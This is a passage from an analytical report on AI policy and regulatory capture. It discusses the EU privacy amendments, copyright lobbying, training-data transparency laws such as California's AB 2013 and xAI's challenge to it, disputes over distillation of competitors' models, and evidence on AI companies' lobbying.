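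In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish regulator asked it to. Meta called the pause a step backwards for European innovation. That September it organised an open letter, which companies such as Spotify and Ericsson also signed, asking for quick and consistent decisions that would allow training on European data. The EU's data-protection authorities said in December that legitimate interests could justify training, depending on the case. Meta began training in May 2025 and gave users a form to object. It had largely obtained the permission it sought to train by default, without a change in the law.

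Google has made a similar complaint about American policy. It told the White House in 2025 that copyright, privacy and patent policies "can impede appropriate access to data", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google and OpenAI seek ending of copyright restrictions for AI training*.

The European Commission proposed to make it easier to train AI on personal data in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law published in November 2025. The package would write into the GDPR that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest. Companies would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, and anyone could object without giving a reason. Developers would also have to try to keep sensitive information, such as someone's illness mentioned in a forum post, out of their training data. They could leave any that remained if removing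 it would take disproportionate effort, provided they stopped the model from revealing it.

A third amendment would narrow the definition of personal data. If a hospital replaced its patients' names with codes, kept the key, and sent the records to a developer that could not realistically identify anyone, the records would still be personal data for the hospital but not for the developer. The developer could use them without following the GDPR. The Commission said it was only writing recent court rulings into the law. In February 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities disagreed and urged legislators to reject the new definition, and a compromise text prepared for national governments later that month left it out. Both those governments and the European Parliament must agree to the package.

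The amendment on legitimate interests would mostly give developers certainty about something regulators already allow. The narrower definition could help them much more, because it would place whole datasets outside the law's scope.

### Privacy techniques as a way around the law

A company can also change its technology so that a law no longer seems to apply. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can do this with techniques they promote as protecting privacy. They borrow the idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how designers of file-sharing networks wrote software to get around copyright law.

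Their clearest example is encryption. In 2018 Google and Mastercard reportedly agreed to match online advertising with purchases in shops. The companies encrypted their customers' details and compared the encrypted versions, so neither could read the other's list. Google said this prevented it and its partners from seeing identifiable information about each other's users. Google could still learn what it wanted to know, which was whether an advertisement had led to a sale.

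In federated learning, a company sends a model to people's phones, trains it there and gathers only the resulting adjustments, instead of collecting everyone's messages on a central server. The company can then argue that it never collected the messages. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that privacy techniques like this would make it impossible for certain systems to comply with parts of the draft AI Act, including a duty to give officials direct access to datasets. It wanted the Act to give priority to these techniques.

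The third technique is synthetic data, artificial examples that usually come from another AI model. If a developer trains one model on real photographs and a second only on the first model's pictures, it can argue that the second used nobody's personal data and no copyrighted work. US courts do not recognise copyright in pictures that lack a human author. Yew and Judge cite a critic who calls this practice "copyright laundering". They add that images from the AI company Midjourney may make up as much as 14% of the training data for Adobe's Firefly, which Adobe advertises as commercially safe. Adobe put the share of AI-generated images at about 5%.

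Yew and Judge deliberately do not assess whether the techniques protect people, which limits what their argument can establish. If federated learning keeps a patient's scans inside the hospital, the company avoids a legal duty by removing much of the danger the duty addressed, and a privacy law should encourage that. The Google and Mastercard arrangement is more troubling because the companies could still learn from customers' shopping habits, even though neither received a readable list of names.

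Synthetic data may be harmless, or it may expose the people whose records were used to make it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 medical records and sells artificial ones. If nobody can trace an artificial record to a patient, the patients lose little. But if only one patient in the region has a certain disease, the model may reproduce that person's record almost exactly, and exempting the copy from privacy rules because it is "synthetic" would leave the patient unprotected. A sensible rule would therefore depend on whether anyone can identify the patient, however the company made the record.

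Developers also escape less of the law than the argument suggests. The developer still had to use real records to train the first model, so the GDPR applied at that stage. An AI-generated picture can infringe copyright if it is too similar to one in the training data, even if nobody owns a copyright in the new picture. Google also did not get an explicit exemption for privacy techniques in the final AI Act. Its 2021 submission is evidence that a company has used the technology as a legal argument, but Yew and Judge offer little evidence that companies developed the techniques for that purpose. Their concern would become more serious if the EU adopted the Omnibus's narrower definition of personal data, because a company that received encrypted or coded records would then have a much stronger case that the law didn't cover it.

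### Rights holders lobby too

Publishers and record labels also want laws that would get them paid. In August 2026 the *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026) supported the developers in a California case about AI training. On the same day three publishers' associations, AAP, N/MA and STM, asked to file their own brief in a *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026).

The News/Media Alliance (2025), one of the three, had asked the White House for respect for intellectual property, voluntary licensing, "appropriate transparency" and fair competition. The Authors Guild, the Recording Academy and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA have endorsed the TRAIN Act, a bill in Congress that would let copyright owners obtain training records to find out whether a developer had used their work. The CLEAR Act would make developers tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they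 use, and the Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), which campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, welcomed it. Other bills would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material without permission. Congress had passed none of these bills by late November 2026.

Stigler's theory fits these groups as well as it fits oil refiners. A few large publishers and labels would each gain a lot from compulsory payment, while the public would get slightly more expensive or slightly worse AI products.

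Copyright owners have won laws of doubtful public value before. In 1998, after lobbying by film studios and songwriters' heirs, Congress extended most American copyrights by 20 years, including those on existing works. Copyright is supposed to encourage people to create, but seventeen economists, among them Milton Friedman, told the Supreme Court that the extension gave almost no extra incentive for new works and none for old ones. The Court upheld it in 2003. This episode comes closer to the Carpenter and Moss standard than anything in the AI dispute so far, because there is a definite account of the public interest and an organised campaign for a law that departed from it.

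Demanding payment from AI companies is not automatically capture. If courts decide that training infringes copyright, publishers that collect licence fees will be enforcing rights that the public, through Congress, has already given them. They also have a plausible public-interest argument, which the judge in *Kadrey* took seriously, that fewer people may write books if AI-written ones take most of the sales. It would be capture if rights holders secured payments larger than authors need as an incentive to write, or rules that sent the money mainly to companies with big catalogues.

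Media companies and authors have different interests. Authors Alliance represents authors who want to share their work widely, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) calls the positions of entertainment and big media lobbyists "protectionist". The Justice Department says licence fees would favour established media because they own so much text. Under the HarperCollins deal, an author with one book gets $2,500, while a publisher with 10,000 titles gets $25 million.

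The White House has suggested letting rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. This would save developers thousands of separate negotiations, but a group that controls the rights to most books could also charge more than competing publishers would. Because of this risk, the two big American societies that license songs for public performance have worked under court supervision since 1941.

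Rights holders also supply evidence that serves their case, as industries do when they lobby regulators. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the plaintiffs withdrew one of their key studies in 2026 after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing it. OpenAI is not a neutral source, but it says the court granted its motion.

### Would licensing entrench the richest developers?

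The Justice Department makes an argument about capture in its brief, warning that if training required licences, only the largest technology companies might be able to afford them, which would leave an oligopoly and subsidise old media. The digital-rights group EFF likewise says the copyright cases could decide whether AI develops through an open market or "the whims of an oligopoly".

The sums in known deals give this some support. News Corp's contract is worth about $50 million a year, which is 0.1% of OpenAI's annual revenue of $50 billion but the entire revenue of the small rival in the earlier examples. A start-up that wanted to build a general chatbot would need many such contracts, as well as lawyers to find the owners and negotiate with them. Publishers might not answer a company that could offer only a few thousand dollars.

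But the effect depends on how the law sets the price. A levy of 1% of revenue would cost OpenAI $500 million a year and the small rival $500,000. The Copyright Office found that some developers have trained systems entirely on licensed or public-domain works, although that doesn't show that a start-up could build a leading chatbot this way. The Justice Department itself took no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible. The entrenchment claim is therefore plausible for general models and large negotiated fees, but much less plausible for a levy that rises with revenue.

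The largest developers have fought licensing hard, even though it might protect them from rivals. One reason is that it would probably cost them more than the protection is worth. At HarperCollins's price, licences for the seven million books would cost nearly $12 billion a year. A developer that keeps 40% of extra revenue as profit would need to take about $29 billion a year in revenue from its rivals to break even. The rivals with that much revenue are other very large companies, which could afford licences too.

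The large developers have already trained on enormous amounts of copyrighted material, so a ruling that they needed permission could make them pay damages on top of future fees. A start-up founded next year would have no past training to pay damages for. Foreign competition gives the large developers another reason to oppose a permission requirement, since a Chinese developer that ignored American copyright could offer a cheaper product. Their national-security argument is therefore self-interested, though it could still be correct.

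Having to get permission for everything they use would also weaken AI developers' bargaining power, because the owner of any valuable archive could threaten to withhold it. Under fair use, a developer can choose to pay for the material that is hardest to get, such as today's news or articles behind a paywall, and take the rest from the open web. This arrangement may also give rich companies some protection from competition, because they can buy exclusive or up-to-date material that a start-up can't afford while still using everyone else's work for free.

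The companies' conduct is hard to reconcile with a plan to use copyright as a barrier to entry. The AI Progress coalition rejected statutory licensing at any price, partly on the ground that it would harm small businesses, rather than backing a low flat fee that would stop small firms. The coalition includes the smaller developers Cohere and Midjourney, so its position may be a compromise, but OpenAI also told the White House that Europe's opt-outs hurt "smaller, newer entrants with limited budgets". OpenAI has a financial interest in making this argument, since the same policy would save it billions. If the companies used the argument to secure an exemption that left the public worse off, that would be closer to corrosive capture than to entry-barrier capture.

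AI developers' incentives could change once they have paid for licences. In November 2025 Warner Music settled its lawsuits against two AI music companies, Suno and Udio, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* (2025). Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones. A company in that position has a reason to want the law to make its competitors buy licences too, just as the large textile firms that had met the cotton-dust limits had a reason to keep them. OpenAI had not come to support such a requirement by September 2026, even though it had been paying publishers for more than two years. Music may be a better place to look for the change, because a few labels own most of the popular recordings and a developer that has settled with them has already bought much of what it needs.

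## How AI firms protect their own datasets and model outputs

AI companies that want to train on other people's work rarely reveal exactly what they trained on. Suppose a developer finds that a little-known archive of court briefs makes its model much better at legal questions, and then publishes a list of its sources. A competitor could use the list to find the same archive, and the archive's owner could use it to sue the developer.

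Trade-secret law covers only secrecy from competitors. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and that a company has tried to keep secret. The archive's owner isn't a competitor, because it has no plan to build a model and only wants to be paid. A developer may believe its training was legal and still fear the cost of proving it in court, but that fear isn't a trade-secret interest.

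A company's objection to disclosure sometimes suggests whether it worries more about competitors or copyright owners. Wu reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) that an OpenAI lawyer urged California legislators in December 2025 not to make developers tell copyright owners whether their works were in the training data. Telling a novelist that a model was trained on her books would hardly help a competitor, but it could lead her to sue. Answering millions of such enquiries would also cost money, so fear of lawsuits may not be the whole explanation.

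### What California and the EU require

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California Civil Code section 3111, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since 2022, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information.

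The law has no exemption for small companies, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that it may also apply to businesses that materially modify someone else's model. The law sets no penalty, and a legislative committee's analysis predicted that the state would rely on its general law against unfair competition (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

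Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. A small company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that crawled 5 million domains would list 500,000. A photographer's modest website would probably still not be on that list, and the Commission only recommends that developers answer if the photographer asks whether it was crawled.

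The Commission left out other details to protect trade secrets. Developers don't have to list individual works, reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources, or name the publishers that sold them licences. They give the quantity of data in one of three very broad ranges. The fine for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

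California's legislators described their law as a way to inform consumers, whereas the AI Act explicitly aims to help copyright owners enforce their rights. A developer that objects to the summary the Act requires because it will help people sue is therefore objecting to the summary's purpose.

### What the companies published

OpenAI has published a training data summary under both the California and the European law. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs, while the European summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers a single model in seven pages.

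| Subject | California summary | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets named | None | Common Crawl |
| Amount of data | Trillions of tokens (pieces of text, images or sound) | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video |
| Websites crawled | No information | Categories, such as patent archives and government sites |
| Dates of collection | From about 2018 | About March 2013 to May 2026 for crawled material |
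| Models used to generate training data | None named | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed specialised models |

The European form clearly led OpenAI to disclose more, but the company still gave categories where the Commission had asked for domain names. The dates are also puzzling because OpenAI did not exist until 2015. Either someone else collected the earliest pages or the dates refer to something other than collection.

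The form also has yes and no boxes for whether the developer has licensed datasets from copyright owners. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. It explained that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content or to use material that isn't public, and that it doesn't seek them solely for access to public data. This may accurately describe some complicated contracts, but copyright owners could also have cited a plain "yes" as evidence of a licensing market.

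None of the other developers named the websites they crawled, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The Dublin research group assessed the summaries in the week of 2 August 2026, when the EU's power to enforce the rule began. It gave most of them a C for transparency and lower marks for usefulness. Those grades are a matter of judgement, but anyone can check whether a summary lists domains. Enforcement seems to have increased the number of summaries, since an earlier count by Maynard had found the form completed for only eleven models, none of them from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI.

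Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models, which AIAL found often differed in important ways. Google covered whole families of models in one document, so a copyright owner can't tell which model used which data. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and AIAL found no information in Anthropic's summaries about which domains the company had scraped.

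Competition could explain some of these omissions, but it doesn't explain well why most developers admit to using Common Crawl, a free archive of the web released in dated versions, without identifying the versions. Competitors would learn little from the dates because they can download every version themselves, but a website's owner could use them to check whether a particular page was included. Fear of legal claims seems the more likely motive, although a developer that used nearly all the versions may not have bothered to list them.

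Even a complete list of sources would leave much of a developer's method secret. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such lists do little for accountability while the practices and reasoning behind a dataset stay hidden. Two developers could start with the same archive and produce very different datasets because one filtered it better. Orr regards this as a defect of the laws, but it also weakens the companies' case for secrecy, since they could name their sources without revealing how they filter them.

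The early summaries may determine how much detail other developers provide. Goodwin expects many developers to model their California disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the state accepts that standard, the law will require very little in practice, even without being amended. The EU may require more. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's questions covered copyright.

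### xAI's lawsuit

xAI went further than its competitors and sued California on 29 December 2025. It posted a general summary the next day as a precaution. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked a federal judge to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. The company argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow.

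xAI counts the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them as trade secrets. It gave the example of legal text, which many developers take from courts' own websites. A developer that thought of using less obvious sites might get distinctive material and a better model, and would lose that advantage if competitors found out.

This explains the competitive motive reasonably well, but xAI also told the judge that only competitors were likely to benefit from the law. Authors could clearly use the information too. In November 2026 two publishers and a group of authors filed lawsuits alleging that the companies behind xAI's model Grok had pirated their books for training, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

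Critics of the lawsuit object, in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, that xAI is claiming other people's data as its own secret. This objection isn't quite fair, because xAI cited a case in which a court accepted that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. But a high-level summary could name the data sources without revealing how much xAI used from each. xAI also relied on court orders that protect training data during copyright lawsuits. Those orders show that judges take the competitive danger seriously, but also that a copyright owner's lawyers can examine a dataset without competitors seeing it.

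In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training-transparency law. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, according to PPC Land (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Courts can receive trade secrets under seal, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse xAI's lack of detail.

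xAI did better on free speech. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually win that argument, which was still too little to suspend the law. The company appealed, and a federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

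### Learning from a competitor's model

Companies can also learn from a competitor's finished product through distillation. They send a stronger model many questions, record the answers and train their own model to imitate them. If each answer costs 2 cents, a million cost $20,000, far less than experts would charge to write them. Developers routinely do this with their own models, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) also lists "synthetic distilled data" among the company's sources.

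Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks a contract. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar clauses. A shop that asks ChatGPT for 10,000 product descriptions owns them under OpenAI's terms and may print them in a catalogue, but it may not train a rival chatbot on them. OpenAI needs the contract because American copyright law doesn't protect text without a human author. But the contract binds only people who have agreed to it, so it doesn't bind another company that scrapes the descriptions after the shop posts them online.

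All three developers publicly complained about distillation in February 2026. OpenAI told the US House committee on China that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was disguising its access to American models. OpenAI asked the government to help share intelligence and close off the intermediaries that made this possible. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and argued that this strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China. In a security report, Google called distillation by outsiders a form of intellectual-property theft and advised other AI companies to watch for it.

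The US government then took up the complaint. On 8 September 2026, three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The advisory is a warning, not a legal ruling. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and that Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks that July.

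### The charge of inconsistency

Many authors resent these complaints. A developer that trains on a novel without permission says its model is only learning from the book, as a human reader would, but calls it theft when a competitor trains on its chatbot's outputs without permission. Both the novelist and the developer have spent time and money on something that another company then uses to make its own product.

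The developers' simplest reply is that the competitor broke a promise. Someone who opens an account accepts its terms, whereas a company that copies a public web page may have agreed to nothing. This difference matters legally, but many websites have terms too. Reddit alleges that Anthropic broke Reddit's user agreement, and a developer that expects others to follow its terms should also follow the terms of the sites it copies. Nor is a ban on learning from a product necessarily a good idea just because customers agreed to it, since a powerful seller can put almost anything in its terms.

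AI firms have a stronger complaint about fake accounts. If Anthropic's figures are right, the Chinese developers lied thousands of times to get access they knew Anthropic had refused them. OpenAI, by contrast, says its crawler identifies itself, obeys websites' instructions not to crawl them and does not get around paywalls. But this objection is to deception, so it doesn't apply to a start-up that distils a model openly through a paid account in its own name. Large developers have not always been scrupulous about access either, as Anthropic's library of pirated books shows.

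National security gives the companies a reason to treat some competitors differently. A distilled model might have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and the US government may not want a Chinese company to have it at all. These concerns could justify restrictions on particular countries or abilities, but the terms of service apply to any customer building a competing model. National security wouldn't justify forbidding a French university or a start-up in Ohio to distil a model's skill at writing advertisements.

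The companies could also argue that distillation produces a direct substitute for their product, while a chatbot seldom replaces a particular novel. The ROSS decision gives this argument some support, since ROSS had used a rival's material to compete directly with that rival. But a developer that relied on this argument would have trouble defending its use of newspaper articles, since readers may get the day's news from a chatbot instead.

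The charge of inconsistency is therefore fair when a developer says that learning from its outputs is itself theft, but much weaker when it objects to fraud. A developer could be consistent by accepting that anyone may learn from material they obtained honestly and without breaking an agreement. It would then have to tolerate some distillation and respect the terms of Reddit and other sites.

### A barrier to entry?

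Protection against distillation comes closer to an ideal barrier to entry than any copyright rule. The company with the strongest model loses little under a ban because it has few better models to learn from. The invented small rival in the earlier example makes a profit of $4 million a year. If it had to replace $20,000 worth of distilled answers with a million written by experts at $10 each, the $10 million bill would put it out of business. The large developer would gain about $10 million a year from its customers at almost no cost.

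The rival might instead be able to distil a model that anyone can download, since many of these models' licences allow it. The best of them are some months behind the leading models. That gap may not matter to a company making a specialised legal tool, but it matters a great deal to one trying to match OpenAI or Anthropic. A ban would therefore protect the leaders mainly from their closest competitors, including one another.

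How much protection they would get is uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

Enforcement would also be uneven. An American court can easily order a start-up in Ohio to stop, but it has much less power over a company in Hangzhou that uses false names. A general ban on training with a competitor's outputs, meant to stop Chinese developers, could end up restraining mostly small American ones. A law against fraudulent accounts, or one that cut off named foreign companies, would not affect an honest start-up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests in February were closer to these narrower laws. Lobbying for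 a general ban would be better evidence that they wanted entry-barrier capture, although they could still argue that nobody will pay to develop a model that others can cheaply imitate.

The EU's disclosure form requires developers to name any model on the market that they used for distillation, so companies that resist publishing their own sources could use it to find out who had trained on their outputs. But when AIAL looked in August, it found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, one of the three that Anthropic had accused.

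## How AI lobbying works and whether it changes the law

AI companies have asked governments for dozens of changes to proposed laws, and governments made some of them. The usual evidence that the requests caused the changes is lobbying spending, which measures only the companies' effort. Lobbyists want their clients to believe the requests worked, and the companies' critics often believe it too.

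### What the companies spend

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every quarter. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported roughly $3 million, which is about what OpenAI now takes in every half hour. Each had reported less than $300,000 for 2023.

These totals include lobbying unrelated to AI and leave out some of the ways companies can influence AI law. Meta's total covers all its lobbying, including on taxes and social media, because the law doesn't require companies to divide their spending by subject. The reports omit lobbying of state governments, where most American AI law has come from, and grants to universities and think tanks. A former official can also advise a company on strategy without registering if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their work for that company.

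Counts of lobbyists are also hard to interpret, because a hospital chain's lobbyist who listed AI among a dozen other subjects counts as much as one who works only on AI. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, cite the advocacy group Public Citizen's finding that the number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them.

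In Brussels, companies declare their yearly lobbying costs in a public register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, added up the digital industry's entries in 2025 and got €151 million a year, up from €113 million two years earlier. According to a figure that Wei and colleagues cite, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with companies or their representatives.

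More recently, AI companies have begun spending on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Meta set up separate funds for state races. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

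Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him over his former job at the data company Palantir. Voters who saw them would have learned little about AI regulation, but legislators elsewhere could see that they might be attacked in the same way if they sponsored an AI bill. That threat can deter legislators whoever wins the election, and it leaves no record when one decides not to introduce a bill.

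Donations seem to help get lawmakers' attention. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend if the request described the people coming as donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

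### Interviews, news articles and public comments

Wei and colleagues tried to study AI companies' influence more directly through 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. Most were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

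Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Some feared, for example, that the companies' voluntary safety policies would become the template for regulation. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academics through funding and shared computing power came up in 10. Control of information came up in nine, and one expert pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Donations came up in only four, but the interviews took place before Leading the Future existed.

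Some of these channels are hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. For example, companies can help pay for technical experts to work in government. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more expertise are sometimes less likely to attempt the most extreme regulation. An office might drop an extreme proposal because an expert showed that it would not work, or because the expert shared the industry's assumptions.

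Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

The interviews are useful evidence of how lobbying happens, but the counts show only how many experts thought a channel was important after someone suggested it to them. Excluding company employees avoided self-serving answers, but it also left out the people who know best what their lobbyists asked for and got.

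In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They urge policymakers to treat regulatory capture as an emergency.

Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from news about regulation and capture that the researchers had shared and collected. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the shared articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles.

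Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any instance they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable method, but another team could easily have coded the articles differently.

The list of mechanisms also includes disregarding and misinterpreting existing laws, which were among the most common findings. In copyright and privacy disputes, the coders could record a misinterpretation because a company publicly said it had acted lawfully. By that standard, Anthropic's argument that it could train on books it had bought might count as capture, even though a federal judge accepted it in 2025.

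Counting disputed readings of the law as capture treats many open legal questions as if courts had already ruled against the companies. It also adds cases to the total in which nobody influenced a regulator, such as when a regulator fines a company for breaking a privacy law. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Neither the articles nor the interviews can show what a law would have contained if nobody had lobbied.

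Public comments on American agencies' proposed rules leave a better record. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected the comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They discarded short and duplicate submissions and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. This doesn't fit the theory of informational capture, which suggests that companies overwhelm officials with technical material and so should cite many sources. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at about three times the businesses' rate.

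About 56% of the organisations cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them made more than half of the self-citations. These 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. A few organisations, not all of them companies, may therefore be trying to fill the record with their own evidence.

Tran and colleagues' data do not quite support their conclusion that businesses act as advocates while civil society groups act more like "honest brokers" who broaden the choices before officials. A group can cite 50 sources that all favour its own position, and a company can provide useful facts from its own operations without citing anything. Many of the businesses in the study also don't develop AI. The study is evidence against the idea that industry captures agencies by overwhelming them with citations, but it doesn't measure private meetings or what officials did with the comments. Many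 of the government's requests never led to a rule.

A better test is to check how the wording of the law changed after a specific request. Three cases have enough of a public record for this.

### OpenAI and the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated systems mainly by their use. A system that screened job applicants would be "high-risk" and would have to meet strict requirements before anyone could sell it, while a system that suggested songs would not. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because the same model can be used for both.

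In 2022 the European Parliament considered expanding the high-risk list to include systems that generate text people could mistake for human writing. That September, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper opposing the idea. The company wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", referring to its main language model at the time. It said that a separate duty to tell people when they were dealing with AI would be enough. Billy Perrigo of *Time* obtained the paper and published the story in June 2023, after Sam Altman had spent weeks calling publicly for AI regulation.

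The text that Parliament approved that month left out the high-risk category OpenAI had opposed, and the final Act relies on labelling, as OpenAI had suggested. However, legislators also added duties for developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, that had not been in the 2021 proposal. These developers must document their models and summarise their training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

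OpenAI's influence on the result is uncertain. Google and Microsoft had also argued that responsibility should fall mainly on whoever uses a model for a risky purpose. That was close to the Commission's original approach, so legislators had a reason to return to it regardless of OpenAI. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 then changed the debate.

It is also hard to show that the public lost. The abandoned category could have put a tool for drafting short stories under rules designed for hiring and policing. A label addresses the worry that readers will mistake a machine's writing for a person's more directly than those rules would, though others may reasonably think labels are too easy to remove.

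European developers also lobbied. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined the developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves. The three governments won some exemptions for freely available models, but the binding duties remained.

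### A code that companies could refuse to sign

The AI Act states the duties of developers of general-purpose AI models in broad terms, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice with the details. Nearly a thousand organisations and individuals took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and a final version in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a simple way to show that they comply with the Act.

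Birhane and colleagues cite the code as an example of capture, arguing that each draft was weaker than the last until protections for human rights became optional. The drafts support part of this argument. Early versions included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of a very powerful model had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider, and kept only four compulsory ones: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

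The final version partly reversed this change. It kept the four compulsory risks but also required developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and to deal with any they judged serious enough. Developers therefore have to consider discrimination but have considerable freedom to decide that the risk is too small to require action.

The developers had unusual influence over the drafting of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that developers got separate workshops with the experts, while most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings. Google and Meta publicly criticised the early drafts. Companies also have leverage over a voluntary code that they lack over a statute, because the code is useless if no major developer signs it. Meta refused to sign the final version, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

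But the experts also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, whereas even a fairly simple program can discriminate against job applicants. Other parts of the Act deal with AI in hiring, and European law already prohibits discrimination by employers. The companies' objections probably affected the drafts, because the experts were consulting them for that purpose. It is too early to know whether the change harmed the public, which depends on how well those other rules catch discrimination that starts in a general-purpose model.

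### Google and the chatbot bills

In early 2026, legislators in six American states considered bills to protect people, especially children, from harmful chatbots. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared the bills with a law that Oregon had just passed and found that they had the same basic structure but added concessions to companies. Five of the six bills exempted chatbots built into another service, which might have excluded popular products from Google and Meta. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims.

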